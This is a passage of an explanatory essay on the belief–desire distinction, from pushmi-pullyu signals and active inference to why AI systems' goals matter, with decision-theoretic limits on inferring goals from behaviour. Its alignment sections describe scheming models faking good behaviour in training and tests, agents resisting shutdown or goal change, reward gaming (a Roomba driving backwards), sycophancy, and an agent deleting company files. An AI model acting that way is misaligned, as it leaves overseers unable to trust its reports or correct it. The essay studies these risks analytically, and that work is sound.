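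A more serious problem is that the belief and the desire seem separable. Someone exhausted or depressed can still believe that the stranger needs help without feeling any desire to help, much like the people Noggle describes who believe in exercise but don't do it. A defender can reply that the exhausted person no longer sees the situation in quite the same way. That may be true, but without independent evidence that their view of the situation has changed, it is hard to distinguish this from keeping the belief and losing the desire.

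### Signals that report and command at once

When a hen finds food, it calls, and its chicks come running. Millikan argues that the call has both descriptive content (there is food here now) and directive content (come here and eat). Selection favoured the call because it brought chicks to food, which requires both that the chicks come and that the food is there. In Millikan's view, the call directly prompts the chicks to run, without their first forming a belief that there is food by the hen, combining it with a desire to eat, and working out that they should go.

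Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations. Other likely examples are the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the dance a honey bee uses to direct others to nectar. Millikan thinks these representations are simpler than a belief combined with a desire, and that beliefs and desires developed later as specializations of them. An animal can use a pure belief or a pure goal only by combining the two, which requires some capacity for inference, whereas a chick can use the hen's call without any.

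Even so, either content can fail without the other. If the hen calls by mistake and there is no food, the report is false even if every chick obeys the command. If there is food but one chick stays where it is, the report is true and the command is not fully obeyed. Similarly, the "too cold" of McCarthy's thermostat can be wrong about the room, and it can also fail to warm the room because the furnace is broken.

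Whether an animal's signal is a single state depends on what else the animal can do with it. If a chick that had just eaten ignored the call but went to the spot an hour later, when it was hungry, it would have kept the report without the command, and the two would no longer be one state. Bees may already partly separate the report from the command. Millikan cites evidence that a bee marks the nectar on an internal map, and that it ignores a dance pointing to a place where it has previously found a large body of water. Millikan still counts the dance as a pushmi-pullyu signal, assuming that a bee uses the mark only to fly there and collect nectar. But a bee that checks the dance against its map is treating it at least partly as a report that could be false.

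People may have such states too. Someone who intends to see the dentist at three has a state that gets them there, and they also treat the visit as a fact when deciding when to meet a friend. Millikan suspects that one representation does both jobs, since storing it twice would be wasteful. Here, unlike in the hen's call, the descriptive and directive contents are the same. Millikan also mentions cells in a monkey's premotor cortex that fire both when the monkey is about to pick up a small piece of food with its fingers and when it sees another monkey do so. A researcher who recorded only those cells could not tell whether the monkey was about to act or was watching.

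Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the pushmi-pullyu category, combined with the core of Millikan's own theory of content, implies that *all* representations are pushmi-pullyu. For example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the closet leads whatever uses it to do something, so it seems to have a directive side too. If that were enough to make a representation pushmi-pullyu, the umbrella belief and the hen's call would be of the same kind, and the contrast Millikan wanted between them would be lost.

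A defender can reply that the contrast does not depend on that theory of content. Depending on what someone wants, the umbrella belief can lead them to fetch the umbrella, lend it to a neighbour or conclude that Susan returned it, whereas the hen's call leads to only one response. The difference is in how flexibly an animal uses a state, which is a matter of degree.

### Preferences as expectations

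Predictive-processing theories describe the brain as constantly predicting the signals it will get from the senses. When a prediction and a signal disagree, the brain can revise the prediction, which is perception, or move the body until the signal matches, which is action. A single kind of state seems to fill the roles of both beliefs and desires. Yon, Heyes and Press explain in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that, on this account, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry.

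*What do predictive coders want?* (Klein 2018) discusses the dark room problem, an old objection to theories on which creatures want only to avoid prediction errors. Such a creature should find a dark, silent room and stay in it, because nearly every prediction comes true there. The usual answer is that creatures have optimistic expectations, such as having a full stomach and a body temperature of around 37 degrees. In the dark room the creature's stomach empties, so it has to go out and eat to make that expectation true again.

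This works only if the creature keeps expecting a full stomach while its stomach is empty. Under Smith's test, an expectation that persists in this way counts as a desire, even if the theory doesn't call it one.

Yon and colleagues argue that such an expectation can't be a belief at the same time. In these theories the brain gives its prediction and the incoming evidence each a weight, called precision, and more weight on one means less on the other. As a simple illustration, suppose a creature predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees and its senses indicate 35. With 95% of the weight on the prediction, its estimate is 0.95 × 37 + 0.05 × 35 = 36.9. The prediction barely changes and can drive the creature to seek warmth, but the estimate is almost 2 degrees too high. With 10% of the weight on the prediction, the estimate is an accurate 35.2, but the prediction does little to drive the creature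 to seek warmth.

People can clearly represent how things are and how they want them to be at the same time. Someone reaching for a mug knows where their hand is throughout, and corrects its path if something knocks it off course. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish where the hand is from where it should be, but they think other levels must. They also point to addiction, in which people can feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect to be unrewarding.

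According to Junker and colleagues, Andy Clark replies that desires are predictions about what one *would* observe if one acted. For example, "If I reached out, I would feel the mug" can be true while my hand is still at my side. The weight the brain gives such a prediction determines whether it leads to action, so Clark still needs only one kind of state.

Klein raised a further difficulty in 2020. Suppose a person drinks because of the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction must resist contrary evidence, or a person who went thirsty all afternoon would learn that they don't drink when thirsty. But it must change when they learn that the water is contaminated. One could add exceptions ("unless the water is contaminated"), but the list would be endless. A Humean can say that the person's beliefs still follow the evidence and that they now prefer bottled drinks to tap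 water.

A newer version of the theory, often called active inference, handles such cases better. An agent of this kind compares whole sequences of actions, called policies, by a score called expected free energy. In the notation of van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, slightly simplified, the score *G* of a policy π is:

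$$G(\pi) = -\Big[\,I(\pi) + \sum_{o} q(o \mid \pi)\,\ln p_C(o)\Big]$$

*I*(π) is how much the agent expects to learn by following the policy. The sum runs over possible observations *o*, where *q*(*o* | π) is the probability the agent assigns to *o* under the policy and *p*<sub>C</sub>(*o*) is how strongly the agent prefers *o*. The agent chooses a policy with probability proportional to e<sup>−*G*(π)</sup>, so it is more likely to choose policies with lower scores.

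Van Oostrum and colleagues apply this to a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a loss in the other. Their agent prefers a reward, nothing and a loss in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, or 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 as probabilities. For simplicity, suppose it has seen a reliable cue and is certain the reward is on the left. It has nothing more to learn, so *I* is zero for both arms. Going left scores −ln(1/2) and going right scores −ln(1/6), which makes the agent three times as likely to go left as right. If a programmer swapped the preferences for reward and loss without changing the agent's beliefs, it would be three times as likely to go right as left.

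Before seeing the cue, the agent thinks each arm is equally likely to hold the reward. If it looks one step ahead, entering an arm and reading the cue offer the same information gain, ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because either would tell it where the reward is. But entering an arm risks a loss, so its total in the square brackets is 0.69 − 1.24 = −0.55, compared with 0.69 − 1.10 = −0.41 for reading the cue. Reading the cue is therefore the better choice.

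The preference *p*<sub>C</sub> is a probability distribution, as are the agent's beliefs, and some of the theory's developers call it a belief. Junker and colleagues quote a 2022 textbook by Parr and others that describes a preference as "simply a belief about what it expects to do". They reply that "belief" in this literature is just a technical word for a probability distribution, and that what a distribution does depends on the system around it. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep *p*<sub>C</sub> distinct from the agent's model of the world.

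Junker and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue but lives where everything is blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), who include Karl Friston, the originator of active inference, likewise say in *Active Inference* that the theory preserves the division between belief and desire. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) address the complaint that the theory's mathematics has no term for desires.

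Storing preferences separately from beliefs does not keep the two distinct if the agent revises both in the same way. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 model by Sajid and others in which an agent learns to prefer whatever it observes most often. In simulations where it met obstacles more often than the goal, it came to prefer obstacles and sought them out. Junker and colleagues compare the agent to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that they must like spaghetti. The agent's preferences and expectations come to match, so the distinction between them disappears even though its programmers stored preferences in a separate table.

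An agent's preferences can also affect its beliefs when the two are represented separately. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) reports simulations of agents with bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. Changing the precision altered how an agent used evidence, and changing its preferences altered which outcomes it sought. But changing the preferences also altered what the agent learned about its own body, although preferences played no part in the learning rule. An agent set on relieving one need experienced a narrower range of bodily states and so learned little about the rest. Finding that such an agent's beliefs change when its goal is altered therefore does not show that the goal and the beliefs are the same state.

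### Goals without a place of their own

A programmer can find the table of preferences in an active-inference agent because someone wrote it. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) points out that the literature has largely overlooked how to choose the table's contents. Nobody writes such a table for a trained neural network, and training may not produce one.

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. People who worry about the goals of AI systems often picture the clean kind, in which a "goal slot" is attached to a "goal-pursuing engine" made up of a world model, an ability to reason about means and ends, and other skills. Changing what is in the slot would make the same engine pursue a different goal. In the messy kind, behaviour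 that looks aimed at a goal comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations set off, and it is much harder to tell which parts are goals, beliefs or skills.

If the warehouse robot were clean, an engineer could change *blue shelf* to *red shelf* in one place, and the robot would carry boxes to the red shelf just as well. In a messy robot, one learned response might turn the camera towards anything blue, another might slow the wheels when blue filled the view, and a third might loosen the grip at the height of the blue shelf. Together these responses would deliver boxes to the blue shelf, but none of them would be the goal of delivering boxes there. To redirect the robot to the red shelf, the engineer would have to change all three.

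Carlsmith thinks people are somewhere in between. A person can reason their way through a task they have never done before, which suggests that the same reasoning ability can serve many goals. But someone may also have no desire for a cookie until they walk past the jar, and then reach for one without thinking. A bond trader's instincts may beat explicit calculation in the bond market but fail badly in cryptocurrency. Carlsmith expects advanced AI systems to remain somewhat messy in this way, because quick habits suited to particular situations work well for a system with limited resources and a limited range of tasks.

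When values are mixed with skills, they also affect performance. Carlsmith compares two equally capable applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred loves the work for its own sake. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will make him gentler with the animals and his horror will distract him. Giving Bob a new reason to do the job would not turn him into Fred. Similarly, if a network's goals are mixed up with its habits of attention, a small adjustment in training may not be able to change the goals without also changing the network's abilities.

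A capable system can only be so messy, because local habits fail when conditions change. A system that has to handle unfamiliar tasks benefits from reasoning explicitly about how to reach a goal. Carlsmith suggests that a scheming system would need an especially clean kind of goal-directedness. It would behave well only because it had calculated that doing so served some other goal, and it would have to be ready to drop that behaviour later. A helpful assistant could get by with well-trained habits. If that is right, scheming systems, whose goals matter most to find, are also the most likely to have separable ones. Carlsmith offers this tentatively and admits to not being fully clear on the distinction between clean and messy.

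A system can also have a goal that isn't located in any single place. A city's transport policy may be spread over hundreds of timetables and still consistently get commuters downtown by nine. Suppose something blocked the route by which the messy robot's boxes reached the blue shelf. If its three responses adjusted to each other so that boxes got there by a new route, there would be good reason to say that the robot had the goal of getting them there. There would be no such reason if each response continued unchanged while boxes piled up on the floor.

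### What is left of the distinction

After the argument over Lewis's equation, we can no longer assume that what someone wants is independent of what they believe. A person's desires might follow from their beliefs about what is good, and decision theory permits this as long as the beliefs have the right form. But nobody can tell from the content of a belief alone whether it moves the person to act.

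A pushmi-pullyu signal both describes a situation and directs a response, so a state need not be only a belief or only a goal. Its two contents still have separate success conditions, so we can ask both whether the signal is true and whether what it directs is done. In predictive theories, preferences can have the same format as beliefs, since both can be probability distributions. They differ in that the agent revises its beliefs, but not its preferences, in response to evidence about how things are. An agent that learns to want whatever it usually sees revises both, so it lacks even this difference.

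In the messy systems Carlsmith describes, a researcher can't expect to find a goal in one place where they could read or replace it. Such a system may still pursue an outcome consistently when conditions change, but to varying degrees, and it might pursue one outcome in familiar situations and no particular outcome elsewhere.

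## Why the content of an AI system's goals matters

If a goal can be spread over many separate habits, as in Carlsmith's messy systems, finding it will take a lot of work. The case for doing so comes mostly from AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. Alignment researchers make four arguments, all of which have critics: knowing which concepts are active in a system doesn't reveal its goals, a system can know what people want without wanting it too, a system's goals help predict what it will do in untested situations, and a bad goal has to be fixed differently from a false belief.

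### From concepts to attitudes

Suppose a monitoring program raises an alarm whenever the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a language model. The alarm would go off if the model were planning a murder, but probably also if it were summarizing a murder trial or refusing to explain how to make a poison.

Chalmers points out that the same pair of concepts can form *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*, so they don't determine the proposition. Even the full proposition wouldn't determine the attitude, as in the earlier example of the war. The argument also applies to fairness. A system that believes banks often refuse loans to some demographic group may be right and could help catch unfair refusals, but a system that had those refusals as its goal would cause them. Chalmers calls the search for whole attitudes "propositional interpretability".

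The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. Chalmers's sample log records the earlier chess example in four entries: the goal of winning, the judgement about the queen (with credence 0.8), the goal of making the move, and the move itself. If the move turned out to lose, a developer could see from the log that the error was in the judgement, not in the goal of winning.

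No log could be complete, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, which makes the list infinite. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active, the most significant ones, or those that match a search. Recording only active attitudes would be a problem for safety, because the log would omit any goal that nothing had triggered yet. Chalmers would also like the log to record reasons, linking each attitude to the earlier ones that produced it. This would help show whether a system wanted something for its own sake or as a means to something else.

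Chalmers expects this to take decades, though AI researchers have a head start over brain scientists because they can inspect nearly everything a network computes. In early 2025 he noted that existing work paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge. Researchers were therefore learning to record a system's judgements in the log, but not its goals.

### Knowing without caring

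A common reason for optimism is that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what we meant. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered this in an essay whose title became a slogan: the genie knows, but doesn't care. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A capable enough system will work out what its makers meant.
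2. It will use that knowledge, like all its knowledge, to pursue the goals it already has.
3. Its makers gave it those goals before it understood them, and their description left things out.
4. So it may know that its makers meant something else and still pursue what they actually gave it.

MIRI's technical agenda gives an example of the second premise. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent. They understand the process that produced their desires but keep those desires. Even someone who thinks desires are beliefs about what is good can accept this premise, because knowing what one's makers wanted is different from believing that it would be good.

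Bensinger argued that we can't fix this simply by telling the system to do what we mean, because that instruction would also have to become part of the system's goals, at a stage when the system might not yet understand it.

The third premise looks weakest for language models, which learn to predict enormous amounts of human text before developers train them to be helpful. Nobody writes their goals by hand while they still know nothing about human life. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) asked whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should make MIRI more optimistic.

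Barnett distinguishes understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them. Specifying them means having something people can consult that reliably distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Understanding alone doesn't provide this, because a system that understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand human values and always thought it would be hard to make it care about them. But MIRI had also described specifying them as hard, and GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as sensibly as an ordinary person. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes it judged.

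Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied to Barnett that the argument from the complexity of human wishes had always been about preferences. He said that more complicated preferences are harder to instil in an AI, and that an AI doesn't prefer something just because its predictive model includes it. Another critic pointed out that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a very short specification, and nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI safe. Barnett's defenders replied that a person on the phone would be slower and less well informed than the AI, whereas a language model's knowledge could be part of the AI itself.

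One commenter argued that a system with a good world model needs only a short pointer to pick out human values, but that the same is true of other goals. Suppose that specifying the intended goal takes 1,000 bits without a world model and 30 bits with one, while specifying some unwanted goal takes 990 bits without and 20 with. If training makes a goal half as likely for every extra bit, the intended goal is 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times less likely than the unwanted one in both cases. Making the intended goal simpler *relative to* its rivals would help. It might be simpler, since developers choose the training data, but we can't tell whether it is from a system's good answers to ethical questions.

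Another commenter asked what evidence anyone had that GPT-4 was only predicting human preferences and did not share them. This is a fair question, and both sides need evidence for their view. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett allows that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalizes in the natural way. He may be right, but a model that cared about morality would answer most ethical questions the same way as one that only understood it, so the answers are weak evidence for either view.

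Training also affects beliefs and goals differently. A model with false beliefs about chemistry will get chemistry problems wrong, and training will tend to correct those beliefs. Developers also score conduct, so training can correct a bad goal that shows up in conduct. But as in the warehouse example, the right conduct earns the same score whatever the reason behind it, so training has no comparable way to correct a bad goal while the model's conduct is right.

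Barnett's point about specification helps with some designs. The planners described earlier have a separate cost function, and a developer could use a language model to compute it. But a planner that searches for the outcome the language model rates highest may well find one that the language model overrates.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bensinger's argument concerns knowledge of human wishes. Nick Bostrom (2012) makes a more general claim in *The Superintelligent Will*, that in principle almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A system could be excellent at all three and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

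Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis fits well with Hume's separation of belief from desire but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs about what is good motivate whoever holds them, a highly intelligent system might never acquire those beliefs, or it might have other desires strong enough to override them.

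*General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version in three steps. It first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially any goals could exist. It then argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with a very wide range of goals. Finally, it extends this second claim to any superintelligence that people could build, directly or indirectly.

The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that it doesn't imply that it's easy to give a system any particular goal. If the thesis is true, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it doesn't follow that bad goals are likely.

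In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to the thesis's assumption that intelligence can be separated from goals and values. Mitchell argues that human intelligence is bound up with goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture, and finds nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that intelligence could exist without them. In Mitchell's view, a generally intelligent AI would probably have to develop its goals through something like an upbringing rather than simply have them inserted.

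This is a good objection to the idea of an AI that has no goal until someone inserts one. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's claim, because upbringings can go badly and clever people can have terrible aims. If Mitchell is right, developers have less control over an AI's goals than the word "insert" suggests, which gives them more reason to check how those goals turned out.

In a later essay, Carlsmith gives a better reason to expect benign goals. Language models learn concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, so these concepts are available when later training shapes the models' motives. Natural selection could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. So the contraception example may mislead us about AI. Carlsmith accepts that a system can have a concept without being moved by it, and claims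 only that having the concept early makes the corresponding motive more likely. Carlsmith also thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look very strange if we understood them properly.

### What goals predict

The argument from prediction has three premises:

1. A record of behaviour covers only the situations that have come up so far.
2. Systems with different goals can have the same record.
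3. What a system does in a new situation depends on its goals together with its beliefs.

If all three are true, knowing a system's goals can help to predict its conduct where the record can't.

Quanta Magazine describes a programmer who wanted a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. The programmer connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba started driving backwards. The front bumper would have recorded few collisions, but anyone who concluded from this that the robot avoided furniture would have been wrong, because it could still hit things while reversing.

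Even a careful record of a more capable system's behavior might not be enough to predict what it will do. Suppose an assistant has given 1,000 honest answers, and its reviewers liked every one. It might be aiming to be honest or to please reviewers. Then a reviewer asks for its opinion of the reviewer's own mistaken theory. If the assistant aims to be honest, it will point out the mistake, and if it aims to please, it will probably praise the theory. Another 1,000 answers like the first ones would not help us predict which it will do.

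Final goals are particularly useful for prediction because, as Bostrom points out, an intelligent agent routinely changes its subgoals when it gets new information but has reason to keep its final goals. Changing them would make it less likely to achieve what it now wants. It might still adopt a new final goal, such as keeping its promises, so that others would trust it. And if a messy system pursues an outcome only in familiar situations, knowing that outcome won't help much in predicting what the system does in other situations.

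Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis suggests that the content of an AI system's goals matters less than this discussion implies, but we still need to know something about that content to judge how far the thesis applies. The thesis holds that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist, whether it wants to cure cancer or count sand, so we could expect it to resist being switched off without knowing its final goal. But this expectation applies to agents whose goals extend into the future, and its strength depends on what else they want. An assistant that strongly wanted to obey its overseers could let them switch it off.

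Chalmers considers the objection that we could in principle predict an AI's behaviour from its algorithm alone, without mentioning goals. He agrees that this will often give better predictions, but argues that it may be too complicated for people to follow, won't explain why the system acted, and may miss general patterns. Predicting from the algorithm also requires someone to have thought of the situation in advance. A developer can run a model on a million prompts and see what it does with each, but this doesn't directly show what it would do with prompts that nobody wrote.

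A more practical objection is that overseers need only good behaviour, since a motive that never affects behaviour harms nobody. This seems right when a system's work closely resembles its tests, as with a chess program. Researchers also have good reason to study behaviour first, because most evidence about goals comes from it. The objection is weaker where a realistic test would be dangerous. Developers can't give a model real control over its own oversight just to see what it does, and a scheming model would behave well in any test it recognized. In those cases they have to extrapolate, and a view about the model's goals is one way to do so.

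### Different faults, different repairs

Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's files deletes the only copy of the company's accounts. If the agent believed there was another copy, giving it an accurate inventory of the files should prevent a repeat. If it wanted to free as much disk space as possible, whatever the company lost, the inventory would only help it find more to delete. In that case, the agent would need to be retrained or restricted in what it can do.

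Training the mistaken agent never to delete accounts would be the wrong repair, because the agent would keep its false belief and might go on to assure the company that its files were safely backed up. Taking away an agent's permission to delete files works whichever fault it has, so this is a sensible first step while the cause is unknown, but it also makes the agent less useful.

Bostrom's point about final goals also implies that an agent might cooperate with attempts to correct a false belief but resist attempts to correct a bad goal. Accurate information helps with almost any goal, so an agent that reasons well should usually welcome having its beliefs corrected, but it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. This assumes that the agent plans ahead and understands what retraining would do.

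It can be hard to tell whether an agent's beliefs or its goals are at fault, because false beliefs produce unwanted instrumental goals. The file agent might have wanted to free disk space only because it misread a message and thought its employer had asked for this above all else. If the log recorded only the goal *free disk space*, the agent would seem to need retraining, when it needed someone to clarify the message. Investigators have sometimes mistaken this kind of confusion for bad intent. Chalmers's proposal to log reasons as well would help, because investigators could trace the goal back to the misread message.

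### How good the goals have to be

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives, and that these drives will lead to catastrophe once the systems are powerful enough. In an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith sees a more general assumption behind this argument, that an AI's motives have to be exactly right.

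Carlsmith largely accepts that if an AI has goals for the long-term future and pursues them extremely hard, even a small error in those goals could lead to a future that people would find worthless. But Carlsmith thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions and reject any option to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize control. The motives that matter most for this concern actions rather than outcomes, much as an honest person refuses to lie without calculating the consequences. These motives don't have to be human-like, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the system actually meets. Carlsmith compares such systems to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes that no person would make.

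This changes which goals matter, and arguably makes the task easier. Developers would need to find out how strongly a system rejects certain actions, rather than whether it shares their hopes for the distant future. Carlsmith admits that the approach has gaps. A system with a long-term goal might find a harmful plan that its prohibitions do not cover, and it is harder to predict how strange motives will carry over to new situations. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people.

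Developers now publish the goals and values they intend their models to have. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) explains why Claude models should act in certain ways, and Anthropic uses the document in training. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) organizes its guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Outsiders can compare a model's conduct with these documents, but the documents don't establish what the model actually pursues. A model that had learned one of them thoroughly might only know what its developer wanted, without wanting the same things. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to generally put human oversight first when Claude's aims conflict, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

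## What mathematics says about inferring goals from behaviour

We can learn from published documents which goals a developer intended a model to have, but to find out which goals it actually has, the obvious place to start is its behaviour. The difficulty is that different beliefs and goals can lead to the same choice. A commuter who leaves an umbrella at home might think rain is unlikely, or might hate carrying umbrellas. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have worked out how much observing more choices can help. Their theorems usually assume the observer has every advantage, including knowledge of every choice the agent would make. Even then, the evidence often fits several different assignments of beliefs and goals equally well, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

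### Trading credence against utility

An outcome with a credence of 0.5 and a utility of 10 adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the expected utility of a choice. An outcome with a credence of 0.25 and a utility of 20 also adds 5. Someone who saw only the choices could not tell the more likely outcome from the less likely one that matters more.

Suppose Asha and Ben run market stalls and must choose their stock before they know the weather. Umbrellas bring in £100 on a wet day and £30 on a dry one, while ice cream brings in nothing on a wet day and £90 on a dry one. Asha's credence in rain is 0.5, and £10 has a utility of 1 for her whatever the weather. Ben's credence in rain is 0.25, but his roof leaks, so £10 has a utility of 2 for him on a wet day and 2/3 on a dry one.

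| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 | 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 2 = 6.5 |
| Ice cream | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 |

Asha and Ben would also agree about any other stock, because a pound earned in either weather adds 0.05 to each of their totals. They will therefore always make the same choices at the market, even though they disagree about the weather.

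The example works because Ben's utilities vary with the weather. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and a constant act has the same consequence in every state. *Context-dependent Utilities* describes Savage's requirement that a person's preference between two constant acts, given some event, must not depend on which event it is. Someone who prefers £100 to £50 must prefer it in both rain and sunshine. Savage proved that preferences which meet all his requirements determine a unique set of credences, and also determine the utilities apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

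To find Asha's credence in rain, an observer could offer her a choice between £100 if it rains and £100 if it stays dry. If £100 is worth the same to her in both cases, she will choose the bet on the weather she thinks more likely. She is indifferent, so her credence is 0.5. Ben is indifferent too, but his credence in rain is 0.25. £100 has a utility of 20 to him if it rains and 20/3 if it stays dry, so both bets have an expected utility of 5. The observer would wrongly conclude that his credence is also 0.5. Ben hasn't broken Savage's rule about constant acts, because he prefers more money to less in all weathers. The rule covers the order of his preferences but not how much more he cares about money when it rains. Savage's credences are unique only if we also assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state, and the observer can't tell from Ben's choices whether this is true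 of him.

Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem, does not need constant acts. In it, people have preferences between propositions, much as they might prefer one piece of news to another. A proposition's value is the weighted average of the values of the ways it could come true, as in David Lewis's argument about desire as belief, which uses this theory.

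As a simplified example, suppose an employee's year can end in promotion, no change or redundancy. Two accounts of the employee fit the same preferences:

| | Pessimist: credence, utility | Optimist: credence, utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.25, 8 | 0.5, 4 | 2 |
| No change | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 0.5, −4 | 0.25, −8 | −2 |

The pessimist thinks redundancy is twice as likely as promotion and the optimist thinks it is half as likely, yet they rank every piece of news the same way. For instance, the news "promotion or no change" is worth 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 to the pessimist and 2 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.7 to the optimist. Both rank it above no change and below a definite promotion.

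If *P* is the credence and *V* the utility, with a value of zero for anything certain, the optimist's numbers come from the pessimist's by this rule, with *c* = 1/8:

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,[1 + cV(X)] \qquad\qquad V'(X) = \frac{V(X)}{1 + cV(X)}$$

Multiplying the new credence by the new utility gives back the original product, *P*(*X*)*V*(*X*). Any value of *c* works as long as 1 + *cV*(*X*) stays positive for every proposition. If utilities had no upper or lower limit, only *c* = 0 would work, so the credences would be unique. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions two ways to get uniqueness, which are unbounded utility and adding separate judgements about which propositions are more probable. Otherwise, any two of the rival credences must rank some propositions differently by probability, as Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory*.

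### Radical interpretation

Philosophers hoped to use these theorems to show that an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a person, say Karla, but nothing about her mind, could work out what she believes, wants and means by her words. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, and Donald Davidson both relied on the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to argue that this was possible.

Lewis told the interpreter to attribute to Karla beliefs and desires that make her behaviour maximize expected utility, and to make sure the beliefs are reasonable given her evidence. Davidson started with Karla's choices between sentences that the interpreter doesn't yet understand. From the pattern of choices, the interpreter first finds the expression that means "not both", which is enough to define "and", "or" and "not". The interpreter then uses the theorem to work out her credences, and so which sentences she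 holds true. Finally, the interpreter looks for the translation that makes as many of those sentences as possible true.

*Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that both plans fail because the theorem doesn't supply unique credences. Karla might compare "It will snow in London in December and I will have a successful career" with the same sentence about Copenhagen. She presumably thinks one is more likely, but her preferences are compatible with either ordering. An interpreter could also end up assigning different meanings to her words, depending on which credences they use. Suppose Karla holds a sentence true if her credence in it is above 0.5. One set of credences that fits her preferences might give two sentences 0.6 and 0.4, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The interpreter would then try to make a different sentence come out true in each case.

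Decision theorists know several ways to make the credences unique, but none suits the interpreter. Savage's theory requires preferences about acts that nobody could perform, such as one that has the same consequence whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can offer Karla a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but no such choice shows which of the two conditionals she prefers. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions Karla finds more probable, but the interpreter was supposed to discover those facts.

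Davidson thought that the remaining freedom of interpretation was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. That comparison fits the zero point and unit of utility, but not Karla's opinion about London and Copenhagen. Lewis replied that if several interpretations remain and Karla's own attitudes are not indeterminate in the same way, we haven't yet found all the constraints. This is reasonable, because the theorems use only Karla's preferences, while the interpreter also knows everything physical about her brain. The objection defeats the attempt to derive her beliefs and desires from her choices using existing theorems, but it doesn't show that the physical facts as a whole leave them undetermined.

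### Many rewards for one policy

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they try to infer the goals of a machine, animal or person. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is a method for finding a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward to behaviour. The agent's policy determines what it does in each state, and the environment determines where each action leads. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later counts 90% as much.

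In Ng and Russell's basic version, the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, and assumes that the policy is the best possible one for the agent's reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their central theorem. If *R* lists the reward for each state, the policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

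$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0$$

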